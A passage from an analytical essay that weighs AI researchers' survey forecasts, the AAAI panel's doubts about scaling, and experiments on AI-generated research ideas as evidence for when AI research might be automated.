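Only 7.6% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI or something similar would arrive. This was the strongest answer available, so the rest were not necessarily guessing blindly. On a similar question about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3% chose "a great deal". In total, 1,113 people chose either that or "a lot" (defined in the survey as having thought enough to have one's own views), while 621 chose one of the two lowest answers. A reasonable guess is that many respondents had an opinion about when HLMI would arrive but few had studied the question.

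Respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come toward human-level performance since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues extended each person's rate of progress into the future, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL. The 19-year figure is probably too high, because the calculation assumes a constant pace and 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area.

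Reaching human level in one area is much less than automating every job, so these figures are compatible with the late dates. But the respondents who gave late dates clearly weren't just extrapolating from the progress they had seen themselves. They may have thought that some areas were much harder than their own, that progress would slow down, or that a job requires more than these abilities combined. Each of these beliefs could be the start of a good bottleneck argument. They may also never have compared the two answers.

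Written explanations could have settled some of this. AI Impacts mentions in a footnote to its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that a random subset of respondents received additional open-response questions. But the only written answers about timing that Grace and colleagues tallied in the journal article are the names of the last jobs to be automated, and they published no analysis of why respondents chose their dates. Such an analysis would be a lot of work, but it can be done at this scale. For *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a Responsible AI UK team sorted thousands of researchers' written answers by hand, though those answers were about what worried the researchers and don't help explain the dates.

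### Did academics give later dates?

Grace and colleagues did not publish separate forecasts for academics and industry researchers, so the survey can't confirm that academics expect automation later. They looked up where samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents worked. Industry researchers were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, so the survey overrepresents academics.

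The underrepresentation of industry researchers probably had little effect on the dates. Suppose that 30% of the non-respondents worked in industry. The share would then be about 18% among respondents and 28% among everyone invited. If industry researchers expected HLMI ten years earlier than academics, correcting for this difference would make the average date only about one year earlier. The gap between the two groups would have to be much larger than ten years to explain much of why the dates are so late.

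The survey also shows no sign of an enormous gap between academic and industry respondents. Grace and colleagues tested whether respondents' backgrounds, including where they worked, were associated with their views on the arrival or effects of HLMI, and found no significant association for most factors. The two groups gave nearly the same answers about the effects of HLMI, with a median chance of an extremely bad outcome of 5% in both. However, "industry" here means any company, so the survey would probably miss a difference between universities and the few companies that are trying to automate AI research.

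The clearest difference was between regions. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. Neither time in the field nor number of citations had a significant effect. If long experience of failed predictions made people cautious, those with more years in the field should have given later dates. But each of these two comparisons involved only a little over 200 people, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected.

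### Criticism of the survey

Much of the criticism has been about whether the respondents were representative. Katja Grace, who leads the survey for AI Impacts, answered critics in the *FAQ* who called the response rate low. She wrote that 15% is normal or better for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 online surveys suggests that about 10% is typical when more than 20,000 people are invited. The survey assigned questions at random, and some critics mistook this for many respondents refusing to answer. 95% of those who started the survey finished it.

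Some also suspected that people worried about AI had been especially keen to take part. Grace replied that the invitation had not mentioned risk, and that too few people had a particular interest in the subject to have driven the results. This defends the sample convincingly, but it weakens the case for treating the dates as expert judgments, because it relies on most respondents not having specialized in the question.

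Critics also asked whether it makes sense to collect guesses about something so uncertain without a well-supported model. AI Impacts accepts that the forecasts are inconsistent and unreliable. It argues that governments have to act on some guess anyway, and that the guesses of thousands of well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision. That is a fair reason to run the survey, but a weaker one for relying on a particular year, especially when that year changes by decades depending on how the question is worded.

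Adamczewski was more concerned with how Grace and colleagues analyzed and presented the answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points. In the worst cases, it fitted two points and missed the third. One respondent put the chance of a milestone within 150 years at 90%, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. However, when Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that matched every point, the combined forecast hardly changed.

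Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cited the preprint and found seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Readers of those six would have learned that AI researchers expected machines to match people at everything by 2047, but not that a slightly different question had produced a date of 2116. Someone could just as easily present AI researchers as skeptics by quoting only the 2116 date.

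Adamczewski made selective quotation harder by treating HLMI and FAOL as two versions of one question and combining the answers with equal weight. With medians instead of averages, the combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The 2073 date is no more reliable than the answers used to calculate it. If most of the FAOL group misread their question, for example, their answers still get half the weight.

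Adamczewski also showed how widely the respondents disagreed. For 2048, the middle half of the forecasts ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance, and a quarter were below 1%. Some of this spread comes from differences in question wording, but people who answered the same question in the same format also disagreed widely. Among those asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years. Respondents don't seem to have realized how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked how far their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% answered "a lot".

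## The doubt that scaling will produce general AI

In the survey in the AAAI panel report, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce *general AI* (also called artificial general intelligence, or AGI), which roughly means a machine that can match people at any intellectual task. *Scaling* means improving AI with more computing power, more data and larger models, but without new methods. Based on this result, several news outlets reported in 2025 that most AI researchers doubted the industry's route to general AI. Fortune (2025) contrasted the result with the forecasts of company leaders such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had said that general AI could come as early as 2026.

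Unlike the dates in the 2023 survey of AI authors, this result came with reasons. The AAAI panel wrote a chapter on general AI that lists abilities current systems lack, and a bottleneck argument depends on identifying such an ability. But the survey question did not cover dates or the automation of AI research. Inferring from the 76% that AI research will be automated late takes several more steps, some of them doubtful.

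### The question and its wording

AAAI's staff sent out a long survey on the panel's topics to get views from across its community. Respondents volunteered through an open call, so they were not a random sample. About two thirds of the 475 respondents were academics, and just over half were in North America.

Respondents judged how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce general AI, according to O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. The 76% combines those who thought this "unlikely" with those who thought it "very unlikely", so it includes people who gave scaling a one in four chance as well as people who thought it hopeless. Live Science turned this into a much stronger claim in its title, *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*.

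Live Science and Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* also reported the figure as 76% of all 475 respondents. That is probably wrong, because respondents answered questions only on the topics they chose. Slightly over 55% of them (about 260) answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% (about 150) answered those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body). If the number who answered the questions on general AI was between these, the 76% represents only about 110 to 200 people. Chance alone would typically move a result from a group that size by no more than 5 to 7 percentage points, which is too little to overturn the majority. It is harder to tell whether the people who chose the topic were typical, since it may have attracted both enthusiasts and people who were tired of hearing about general AI.

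Journalists also changed what the question was about. Live Science wrote about scaling up large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Jones, in *This AI combo could unlock human-level intelligence*, wrote that AAAI had asked whether neural networks alone would be enough. Neural networks are a much broader family of learning systems that includes language models. A researcher could therefore doubt that scaling up language models will be enough and still expect a new kind of neural network to succeed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made only the narrower claim, reported by Fortune, that larger language models alone would not be enough to reach human-level AI. Because he worked at Meta, his view also shows that the doubt wasn't confined to universities.

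The answers also depend on what people mean by general AI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the field has no formal definition of it and no agreed tests for it. Francesca Rossi, the panel's chair, likewise says in IBM's *Beyond big models* that people use the term differently. Live Science described general AI as the point at which machines learn at least as effectively as people. A system that stops learning after its training would not meet that definition, no matter how much research it could do.

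At the other extreme, four academics at the University of California San Diego argued in a comment for *Nature* that general AI is already here. Johnson, writing about their argument for the university, cites a 2025 Turing test, in which judges tried to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. If the four academics are right, the AAAI question was out of date when AAAI asked it. But their view doesn't imply that the automation of AI research is close, because passing for human in a conversation is far easier than doing an AI researcher's job.

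### How much symbolic AI?

Answers to another question in the survey suggest that many respondents thought *symbolic AI* was missing from current approaches. Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit statements and uses rules to draw conclusions from them, as a proof-checking program does. AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least 50%, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or less.

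No answers fell between 25% and 50%, so respondents were evidently choosing from a few fixed options. About 37% chose 50%, and a few of them may have meant only that both kinds of AI matter.

The meaning of "50% symbolic" is also unclear. When a language model writes a program, runs it and reads the output, the program is symbolic and the model is a neural network. The symbolic share of that system could be tiny or large, depending on whether it is measured by computing time, lines of code or reasoning steps. If this kind of tool use counts, companies are already building partly symbolic systems, and the need for symbolic methods is no reason to expect a long delay.

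Respondents also had a fairly loose idea of reasoning. Only 37.4% thought a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, and 23.7% thought it must use a formal system and a solver (a program that searches for answers satisfying exact rules). Far more wanted it to be able to take in knowledge (77.5%) or give explanations (72.5%). So the call for symbolic methods may partly reflect a wish for systems that people can understand and check, rather than a prediction about what will work. Most of these respondents (79%) also said reasoning was relevant to their own research, so they probably know the strengths of symbolic methods better than most people do, but they may also overrate them.

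### Why more scale might not be enough

There are two quite different reasons to doubt scaling. One is that it gets too expensive. As computing power grows, a language model's errors in predicting text shrink in a regular way, which a simple formula can describe:

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *k*/*C*^α

Here *L* is the average error, *C* is the computing power used in training, *E* is the error that no model could avoid, and *k* and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If α were 0.1, halving the avoidable part of the error would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much computing power. Halving it again would take about a million times the original amount.

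*How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), a review, cites these diminishing returns as a reason to ask whether scaling has limits. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents, accepts that scaling is effective but regards diminishing returns as an inevitable bottleneck. Whether companies can afford to keep scaling depends on the supply of computing power. The formula can't show whether they need to, because it relates computing power to prediction errors, not to the abilities a researcher needs. A small reduction in error might bring an important new skill or no noticeable change.

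The other reason for doubt is that if a system's design gives it no way to do something, a larger system with the same design may not be able to do it either. This would apply even if computing power were free. The AAAI panel's list of missing abilities mostly raises this kind of doubt.

### The missing abilities

The Decoder reports that the panel's researchers found current systems weak at long-term planning, continual learning, episodic memory, causal reasoning and interaction with the real world. Several of these weaknesses stem from poor *generalization*, the ability to cope with situations unlike those in the training data.

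The list has support from people at companies as well as academics. The outside contributors to the chapter on general AI included Peter Norvig of Google, Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research and the academic Yoshua Bengio. *Position* quotes a 2023 essay in which Norvig and a co-author argued that language models had already achieved the most important parts of general AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a similar list in an interview excerpted in the forum post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, naming reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory as missing. People at companies and universities can agree about the gaps but disagree about how long it will take to fill them.

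**Long-term planning** means choosing steps toward a distant goal and revising them when something goes wrong. Hierarchical planning breaks each action into smaller actions, and those into smaller ones still. For example, finishing a research project includes running the main experiment, which includes finding out why the data won't load.

The panel's chapter on reasoning explains that a language model might struggle with this because it learns patterns of plausible reasoning from text, with no guarantee that its conclusions are correct. According to the chapter, such guarantees are especially important for AI agents that operate on their own. Over a long plan, even rare mistakes add up. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it also notices and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, its chance of finishing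 with none uncorrected rises to about 90%. Better self-correction could therefore make much longer plans possible.

Something like this seems to have happened in 2026, when Claude came to lead about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research under human supervision. It could hardly have done so without planning many steps ahead. Planning a single task is therefore no longer a convincing obstacle, though planning a months-long project may still be one.

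**Continual learning**, which means continuing to learn from experience after training ends, is probably the clearest example on the panel's list of something that scaling alone wouldn't supply. A person who spends a year on a research project usually gets better at that kind of research. A language model gets nearly all its knowledge in training, and ordinary use doesn't change it. Developers can train it further, but neural networks tend to lose some of their earlier skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A larger model may know more at the start, but its size doesn't give it a way to keep improving with experience.

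**Episodic memory** is the memory of particular events, such as what went wrong in last Tuesday's experiment. A language model can use the text in front of it, but it doesn't automatically keep a record of earlier sessions. The blog post *Continual Learning* discusses a 2025 paper in which Hendrycks and colleagues compared AI with the main human cognitive abilities. They found real progress in some areas but effectively none in storing long-term memories.

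Developers can partly get around both problems by having a model write notes and read them in the next session. Notes are a poor substitute for skill, but they may be good enough for much of AI research, where the code, results and records of each run are already in files. Claude's progress at Anthropic is some evidence for this. Either its memory improved a great deal during 2026, or much of AI research doesn't require much memory, and both possibilities weaken the case for a long delay. But the human supervisors may still have been helping by remembering what the team had already tried.

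**Causal reasoning** means working out what would happen if something changed, rather than knowing which things usually occur together. Suppose the larger models in a study made fewer errors but were also trained on more data. To find out whether size or data made the difference, a researcher has to vary one and keep the other fixed.

The panel's chapter on embodied AI argues that systems which passively take in text or video typically learn correlations, while an agent that acts in the world can test and revise its ideas about causes. More text wouldn't solve this problem. But an AI with access to a computer can run experiments. For example, it can change one line of code, repeat the training run and compare the results. The chapter also accepts that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning about causes. The objection is therefore a good one for models that only read, but much weaker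 for agents that can run such experiments. Anthropic's ratings apply to whole tasks, so they don't measure how well Claude reasons about causes.

**Interaction with the real world** matters much less for automating AI research, because AI researchers do most of their work on computers. It would matter for automating surgery or plumbing. Of the people who answered the questions on embodied AI, 75% thought embodiment was important for the future of AI research. But the panel saw no intrinsic obstacle to building embodied agents with human-level abilities, and thought the field might already have some or most of the components.

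Generalization is the hardest of these abilities to judge. More training data covers more problems, so a model can seem to generalize better when it has only seen more examples. Doubters think such a model will fail at research, where the important problems are new. According to IBM, some people think AI will need explicit reasoning tools to apply logic instead of predicting likely responses.

Claude's work at Anthropic is a reasonable test because much of the company's code and many of its experimental results are private. However, a task with new details can still resemble thousands of older ones. Success at such tasks also does not show whether a system has the research judgment to choose a worthwhile question that nobody has asked.

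Some respondents may have underestimated even the systems that existed when they took the survey. Henry Kautz, who chaired the panel's chapter on factuality and trustworthiness, told Gizmodo that most people, including AI researchers, underestimate the best AI systems, and that their perceptions are a year or two behind. If Kautz is right, some respondents were judging the systems of 2023.

### From the limits of scaling to a late date

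To turn the doubt about scaling into a doubt about the automation of AI research, one needs an argument like this:

1. Automating AI research requires general AI.
2. General AI requires abilities that current systems lack.
3. Scaling up current approaches won't supply those abilities.
4. Researchers won't soon find new methods that do.
5. So AI research won't be automated soon.

The 76% agreed with something close to the claim about scaling, but they may not have accepted the other premises. The argument needs all four, so it can be much weaker than any one of them. Someone who gave the first premise an 80% chance of being true, and each later one an 80% chance if those before it were true, would give all four together only a 41% chance (0.8⁴). That is too low for this argument alone to make a late date more likely than not, though automation could still be far away for some other reason.

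The weakest premise is that automating AI research requires general AI. A system might do research without matching people at everything else. The Decoder notes that the panel's researchers themselves cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of how specialized AI can speed up science. But AlphaFold does one well-defined job, while AI research consists of dozens of tasks, including some that nobody can specify in advance. A system that automated all of them would need broad abilities, including writing, programming, doing mathematics and making sense of surprising results, and it might need ideas from other sciences.

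That is still much less than general AI. The premise is most plausible if "automating AI research" means that no part of the job needs a person, because the last few parts may need abilities that the others don't. It is much less plausible if people still do a little of the work.

**What counts as a current approach?** When the panel began its work in the summer of 2024, the best-known way to improve a language model was to train a larger one on more text. Developers soon made heavy use of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries something and learns from a reward when it succeeds. They used it to train *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. They also gave models tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code, and combined several models into teams of agents.

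The panel knew about reasoning models. In its chapter on reasoning, it says that research on them is addressing the lack of guarantees in language models, and cites the January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. But it is unclear whether respondents counted these models as a current approach, and the definition can change someone's answer. *Position* argues that the way to general AI is to build systems of agents, and that scaling up a single model won't be enough. Someone who accepts that argument would agree with the 76% if "current approaches" means single models, but disagree if it includes systems of agents.

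It is unclear whether reasoning models count as a new method or a current approach, and either answer is awkward for anyone who uses the survey to defend a late date. If they were a new method, the field had just found an important one and quickly put it to use, so the next might not take long either. If they were a current approach, then the abilities of current approaches were changing fast while people were filling in the survey, and their answers may have quickly gone out of date. A doubter could reasonably reply that reasoning models improved mathematics and coding without solving continual learning, but that argument relies on one missing ability rather than on the survey's general verdict about scaling.

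The AAAI question did not cover how soon new methods might be found. A respondent who thinks scaling will fail belongs to the 76% whether they expect someone to find the missing idea next year or in a century. The panel was also less definite than the headlines, and its chapter on reasoning lists as an open question whether general AI needs breakthroughs beyond both language models and traditional symbolic reasoning.

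AI may also help to find the new methods. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, with AI speeding up research in what could become a runaway loop. Even a much smaller speedup would change the forecast. If a missing method would take 20 years to find at the old pace of research, it would take 10 at double the pace. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about a doubling, but it measured progress on well-specified tasks, and finding an unknown method is not a well-specified task. If AI mainly speeds up coding and experiments, it may help more with improving existing methods than with replacing them.

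Current methods could partly automate research, which would then help researchers find whatever full automation still requires. A forecast that leaves out this effect has a serious gap, because it treats the pace of research as fixed. Doubters who defend a late date therefore need to explain why the missing methods would be hard to find even with a great deal of help from AI.

### The route and the destination

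Many researchers who doubt that scaling will produce general AI probably still expect general AI to arrive. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed people who had recently posted AI papers online, and analyzed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. About 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organizations. When asked whether "artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable", 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed.

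The two results are easy to reconcile. If the same people had given both sets of answers, at least 27% of them would have doubted scaling and thought general AI inevitable, because 51% and 76% add up to 127%. They were different groups, so this is only an illustration. People who thought general AI very likely might also have hesitated to agree that it was inevitable, and some may have disagreed because a war or a ban could prevent it.

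We can't infer much from either result about when researchers expect general AI. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define the term, and the statement gave no date, so a researcher who expected general AI in 2300 could agree as readily as one who expected it in 2030. Those who rejected the statement were more likely to name hype as their main worry about AI, at 10% compared with 2% of those who accepted it. For at least a few of them, doubt about general AI seems to go with a dislike of exaggerated claims.

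AAAI's respondents also seem to have taken the possibility of general AI seriously. According to The Decoder, 82% thought that any general AI developed by a private company should be under public control. People can want rules for something they consider unlikely, but it would be odd for so many to want them if they thought general AI was impossible.

The debate seems to have shifted since 2022, from whether researchers were making much progress toward general AI to whether scaling would be enough to get there, a question in the 2025 AAAI survey. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Only 57% agreed that recent research had brought the field significantly closer to general AI. Agreement was 74% among those who thought general AI should be an important concern for the field and 37% among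 the rest.

At a 2024 ICLR conference workshop, 37% of the researchers polled thought general AI was more than 20 years away. The review *How Far Are We From AGI* suggests that they may have been skeptical of the current approach, or may have thought the field still lacked some fundamental advance or understanding of intelligence. These are the review's guesses, not the respondents' own explanations, but both doubts are common.

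The AAAI panel's list is more useful than either because it is easier to test. Someone who doubts that AI can learn from experience could propose letting a model work on a research project for a month, then checking whether it does the next month's work better than a fresh copy that has only its notes. It is harder to say what would show that the field now understands intelligence.

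## The claim that choosing ideas is harder than testing them

A researcher can accept that AI will soon run experiments and still doubt that it will be able to decide which ones are worth running. Participants in Field and colleagues' interviews raised this difficulty more often than shortages of computing power or data. In 15 of the 25 interviews, the participant distinguished *ideation* (coming up with research ideas and choosing between them) from *execution* (implementing and testing them). Those who did often expected ideation to be harder to automate.

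This doubt is about AI research itself, while the doubt about scaling is about AI in general and needs a further argument to apply to a researcher's work. It is also specific enough that several teams have run experiments on it.

### What the interviews found

Field and colleagues interviewed a non-random sample of 25 people, nine of them academics, for 40 to 60 minutes each. They asked whether each participant saw a clear, continuous path to automated AI research and, if not, what the obstacles were.

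Researchers at the leading companies mostly thought that steady improvements to existing systems would be enough. Academics were more divided, and several thought that automation would need conceptual breakthroughs. Most of the five participants from nonprofits and other companies also saw major obstacles, while people who had left the leading companies had mixed views. The current staff of the leading companies may therefore be the unusual group, either because they know something the others don't or because they have more reason to be hopeful.

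Some of these answers may be misclassified. Field and colleagues gave Claude one anonymized transcript at a time and had it label the participant's position, with "unsure" as an option. The sample prompt they published, for a different question, included the type of organization the participant worked for. If the prompt about the path to automation did too, that information may have biased the labels toward the position expected of an academic or a company scientist. With only nine academics and seven current company scientists, two or three wrong labels would noticeably change the comparison. The general difference between the groups is probably real, because participants themselves described a similar divide between companies and universities.

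One of the three professors saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student. This professor imagined AI searching through all the choices people make when building a model, such as its training settings, and keeping whatever improved performance. If that works, a large enough search may find good methods without much insight.

Participants who were optimistic about automation also separated ideation from execution, so the distinction alone can't explain why academics and company scientists disagree. People who agree that ideation is harder than execution can still disagree about whether AI will master it in two years or thirty.

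### Three reasons to think ideation is hard

The participants had at least three different problems in mind. One doctoral student thought current language models could brainstorm simple ideas but not "groundbreaking paradigm shifting ideas". The student thought such ideas required a deeper intelligence, and added that nobody can tell beforehand which ideas will be groundbreaking.

The same student also argued that most research ideas are mediocre and only a few have a very large effect. Machine learning models tend to learn what is most common in their training data, so a model trained on many ordinary papers may become very good at proposing more of them.

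Two participants thought that AI could easily produce a great many ideas, and that the hard part was "validation", or telling the good ones from the bad. A scientist at a leading company described a similar threshold, arguing that once a model can rank its own answers, progress no longer has to wait for people to do it.

These problems would hold up automation in different ways. If AI can't produce paradigm-changing ideas, it could still do most AI researchers' work, since few of them ever have such an idea. If AI has only typical ideas, a million copies of a model could all propose the same one. If AI can't judge ideas, the damage depends on the resources needed to test a bad one.

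### Judging ideas before testing them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research ideas from experts with ideas from a language model in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing $300 each to write up one idea within ten days. All the ideas were about *prompting*, or finding better ways to word or structure requests to a language model. Such projects need little computing power, so other people could later carry them out.

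Claude 3.5 Sonnet read related papers, produced 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics, and chose the best by comparing them in pairs. To test whether it could judge research, Si and colleagues had it predict which of two conference submissions the reviewers had accepted. It was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. One member of the team also chose the best ideas from the same AI-generated pool, and only 17 of the 49 chosen matched Claude's picks.

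A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 experts scored them without knowing where they came from. The experts rated the AI ideas more novel than the human ones. The AI ideas also seemed slightly less feasible, but the study was too small to be sure.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested whether the ideas worked in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each of them one idea to carry out, 24 from AI and 19 from people. The researchers could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers, again without knowing whether the ideas came from AI or people.

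| Average score, from 1 to 10 | AI ideas, before testing | AI ideas, after testing | Human ideas, before testing | Human ideas, after testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas' scores fell by between one and two points on every measure after testing. The human ideas' scores fell only on the overall measure, and by much less. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. With only 43 projects, though, it could explain the human ideas' small lead after testing. The experiment therefore shows that experts had overrated the AI ideas, but not that AI has worse ideas than people.

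Reviewers who saw only a proposal often assumed that the method would work, while those who saw the finished paper knew whether it had, and also noticed missing comparisons and high costs. The AI ideas were at a practical disadvantage because six of them called for human volunteers to rate a model's answers, and the researchers replaced these studies with automatic scoring to save time and money. But when Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

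Some of the fall may come from how the AI ideas were selected. Each human expert submitted a single idea, while the AI ideas were the winners from a large pool. The most impressive-looking proposal out of a couple of hundred will tend to be worse than it looks, much as the winner of an auction tends to have overestimated what the lot is worth. A person choosing from the same pool with equally unreliable judgment would have the same problem. It still matters for automation, because an AI research system would probably work by producing a huge number of ideas and choosing among them.

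Si and colleagues also found that human experts' scores for an idea before testing mostly had only a weak correlation with its scores afterwards. Among the AI ideas, those rated more exciting before testing tended to become less exciting papers. If experts are this bad at recognizing a good idea before it is tested, AI doesn't need very good judgment to match them.

A doubter could reply that the people who matter are those who think of ideas, not those who review them. The steady scores of the human ideas fit this reply. A researcher who has spent years getting prompts to work may propose only ideas with some chance of working, and may not be able to explain how they know.

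Both studies used only prompting, with a model from mid-2024, so they are weak evidence about AI in late 2026. Anthropic's test of research taste, described earlier, used newer models and suggests that AI's judgment is improving, although Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had gone off course. The 100-hour experiment is still the most direct test of whether AI's ideas are as good as they look, but nobody seems to have repeated it with a current model.

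### Whether AI ideas are too typical

The 2024 study also supports the complaint that models keep returning to the same ideas. Si and colleagues had Claude generate 4,000 ideas on each topic, showing it the titles of its previous ideas and telling it not to repeat them. After they removed near-duplicates, only about 200 ideas per topic remained, or about 5%.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) looked for the same weakness on a much larger scale. Chen and colleagues collected 11,683 papers from machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. A language model extracted each paper's central idea and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it. Chen and colleagues then gave nine other language models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked each for a new idea. For each paper,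 this gave them one human idea and nine AI ideas from roughly the same starting point.

Finally, GPT-5.4-mini sorted all the ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the method they proposed. Two of the researchers checked its labels on 150 papers and mostly agreed with them. About 12% of the human ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47% to 64% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Combining or unifying existing approaches was the main method in 5% of the human ideas and 23% to 39% of the AI ideas. The human papers more often explained or measured something, or pointed out a risk.

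Chen and colleagues summarized the gap with the *total variation distance*:

TVD = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the shares of human ideas and of a model's ideas in category *i*. The result is the share of the model's ideas that would have to move to another category to match the human distribution. When ideas were categorized by the kind of gap they address, this share ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 52% for GPT-OSS-120B.

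The weakness appears only when one looks at thousands of AI ideas together, so a reader who saw them one at a time might not notice anything wrong. The grader scored how precisely each idea identified the underlying problem, on a scale from 0 to 3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60 and the human papers averaged 2.56.

The design probably exaggerates this weakness. Giving a model half a dozen abstracts and telling it to find gaps across them encourages it to connect them. The human authors may have started from a puzzling result or a program that kept failing, and found some of the related papers later. The human ideas also came from thousands of people, while each model had to supply 11,683 ideas by itself. A single professor asked for that many would surely start repeating favorite approaches too.

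That last point is less reassuring for a company that wants to automate its research. The people on a research staff have different habits and obsessions, and the company would replace them with copies of one model. It could use several models or give each copy different instructions, but all nine models in this experiment had the same bias toward connecting things.

### When a computer can test the ideas

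In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) automated the testing of research ideas. In their system, a language model proposes ideas in plain English, a model turns each idea into code, and a cluster of processors runs the experiments. They applied the system to training a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and to improving the additional training that teaches a small model to solve math problems.

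After each round of experiments, the model saw how earlier ideas had performed. It combined and varied the successful ones and also proposed some new ones. Within ten rounds it had made large improvements on both problems:

| Problem | Starting method | Best method from the AI search | Best human method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on math problems (higher is better) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Time to train the small model (lower is better) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

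The human result of 68.8%, which the AI search narrowly beat, came from the best student in a Stanford graduate course that had set the same problem as an assignment. The human time of 2.1 minutes came from a public leaderboard where experts have worked seriously to train this model faster, and their method was more than nine times as fast as the AI's.

The winning math method was also not very inventive. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found that a simpler version of the training algorithm worked better, then tuned its settings carefully. This is close to what the optimistic professor described. But the models also produced many ideas that went beyond tuning, and several closely resembled methods from papers published in the previous three months, which the models had not looked up. So at least some of their ideas were at about the level of a working researcher's.

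Si and colleagues then tried to train a model to have better ideas by rewarding it according to how well each idea performed. The average idea improved, but the best one didn't. On the training-speed problem, versions of two simple, well-known tweaks made up 51 of the 128 ideas in a round at the start and 119 by the end. Complicated ideas often crashed and received no reward, so training pushed the model toward simple ones. This is a problem because a researcher needs one excellent idea much more than a hundred decent ones. The result supports the doctoral student's worry about typical ideas, although the experiment used a fairly small model and one standard training method.

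A search doesn't need a high success rate if each failure takes little time and compute. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent propose changes to the code of another research agent, including how it searched for solutions and managed its memory. The system kept a change only if the new version scored better on a set of AI engineering tasks, measured on data that the agent being changed couldn't see. In eight days it tried 99 changes and kept seven. On four further benchmarks, the final agent matched or beat one that engineers at Weco AI, the company behind the study, had spent two years developing.

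The title slightly overstates the result. Srikanth and colleagues also had one of the improved agents propose changes, and it found further improvements. But the results were too noisy to show whether it was any better at this than the agent the engineers had built. The experiment shows that AI can improve a research tool, but not whether each improvement makes the next one easier.

Ninety-two of the 99 changes failed, which hardly mattered at about two hours each. To see when it would matter, suppose that a share *q* of all ideas are good, and that a judge classifies both good and bad ideas correctly with probability *a*. Among the ideas the judge approves, the share of good ones is

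*qa* / (*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*))

If 7% of ideas are good and nobody screens them first, it takes about 14 tests to find a good one. If a judge who is right 70% of the time screens them, 15% of the ideas that pass are good, so it takes about 7 tests. If the judge is right 90% of the time, 40% of the ideas that pass are good, and it takes 2 or 3 tests.

With two-hour tests, the 70% judge saves about 15 hours for each good idea. With tests that take 100 hours of an expert's time, as in the 2025 experiment, the same judge saves about 760 hours. So the difficulty of judging ideas is a minor obstacle when tests are short but becomes a serious one as they take longer. Much of AI research falls between these two cases, and the cost of a test depends heavily on how much computing power it needs.

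Small-scale tests can also mislead. Si and colleagues did not check whether their winning methods would work on larger models, and acknowledge that they might not. Someone at an AI company still has to decide which small-scale successes to include in a very expensive training run, and cannot try them all at that scale.

### Mathematics as a second test

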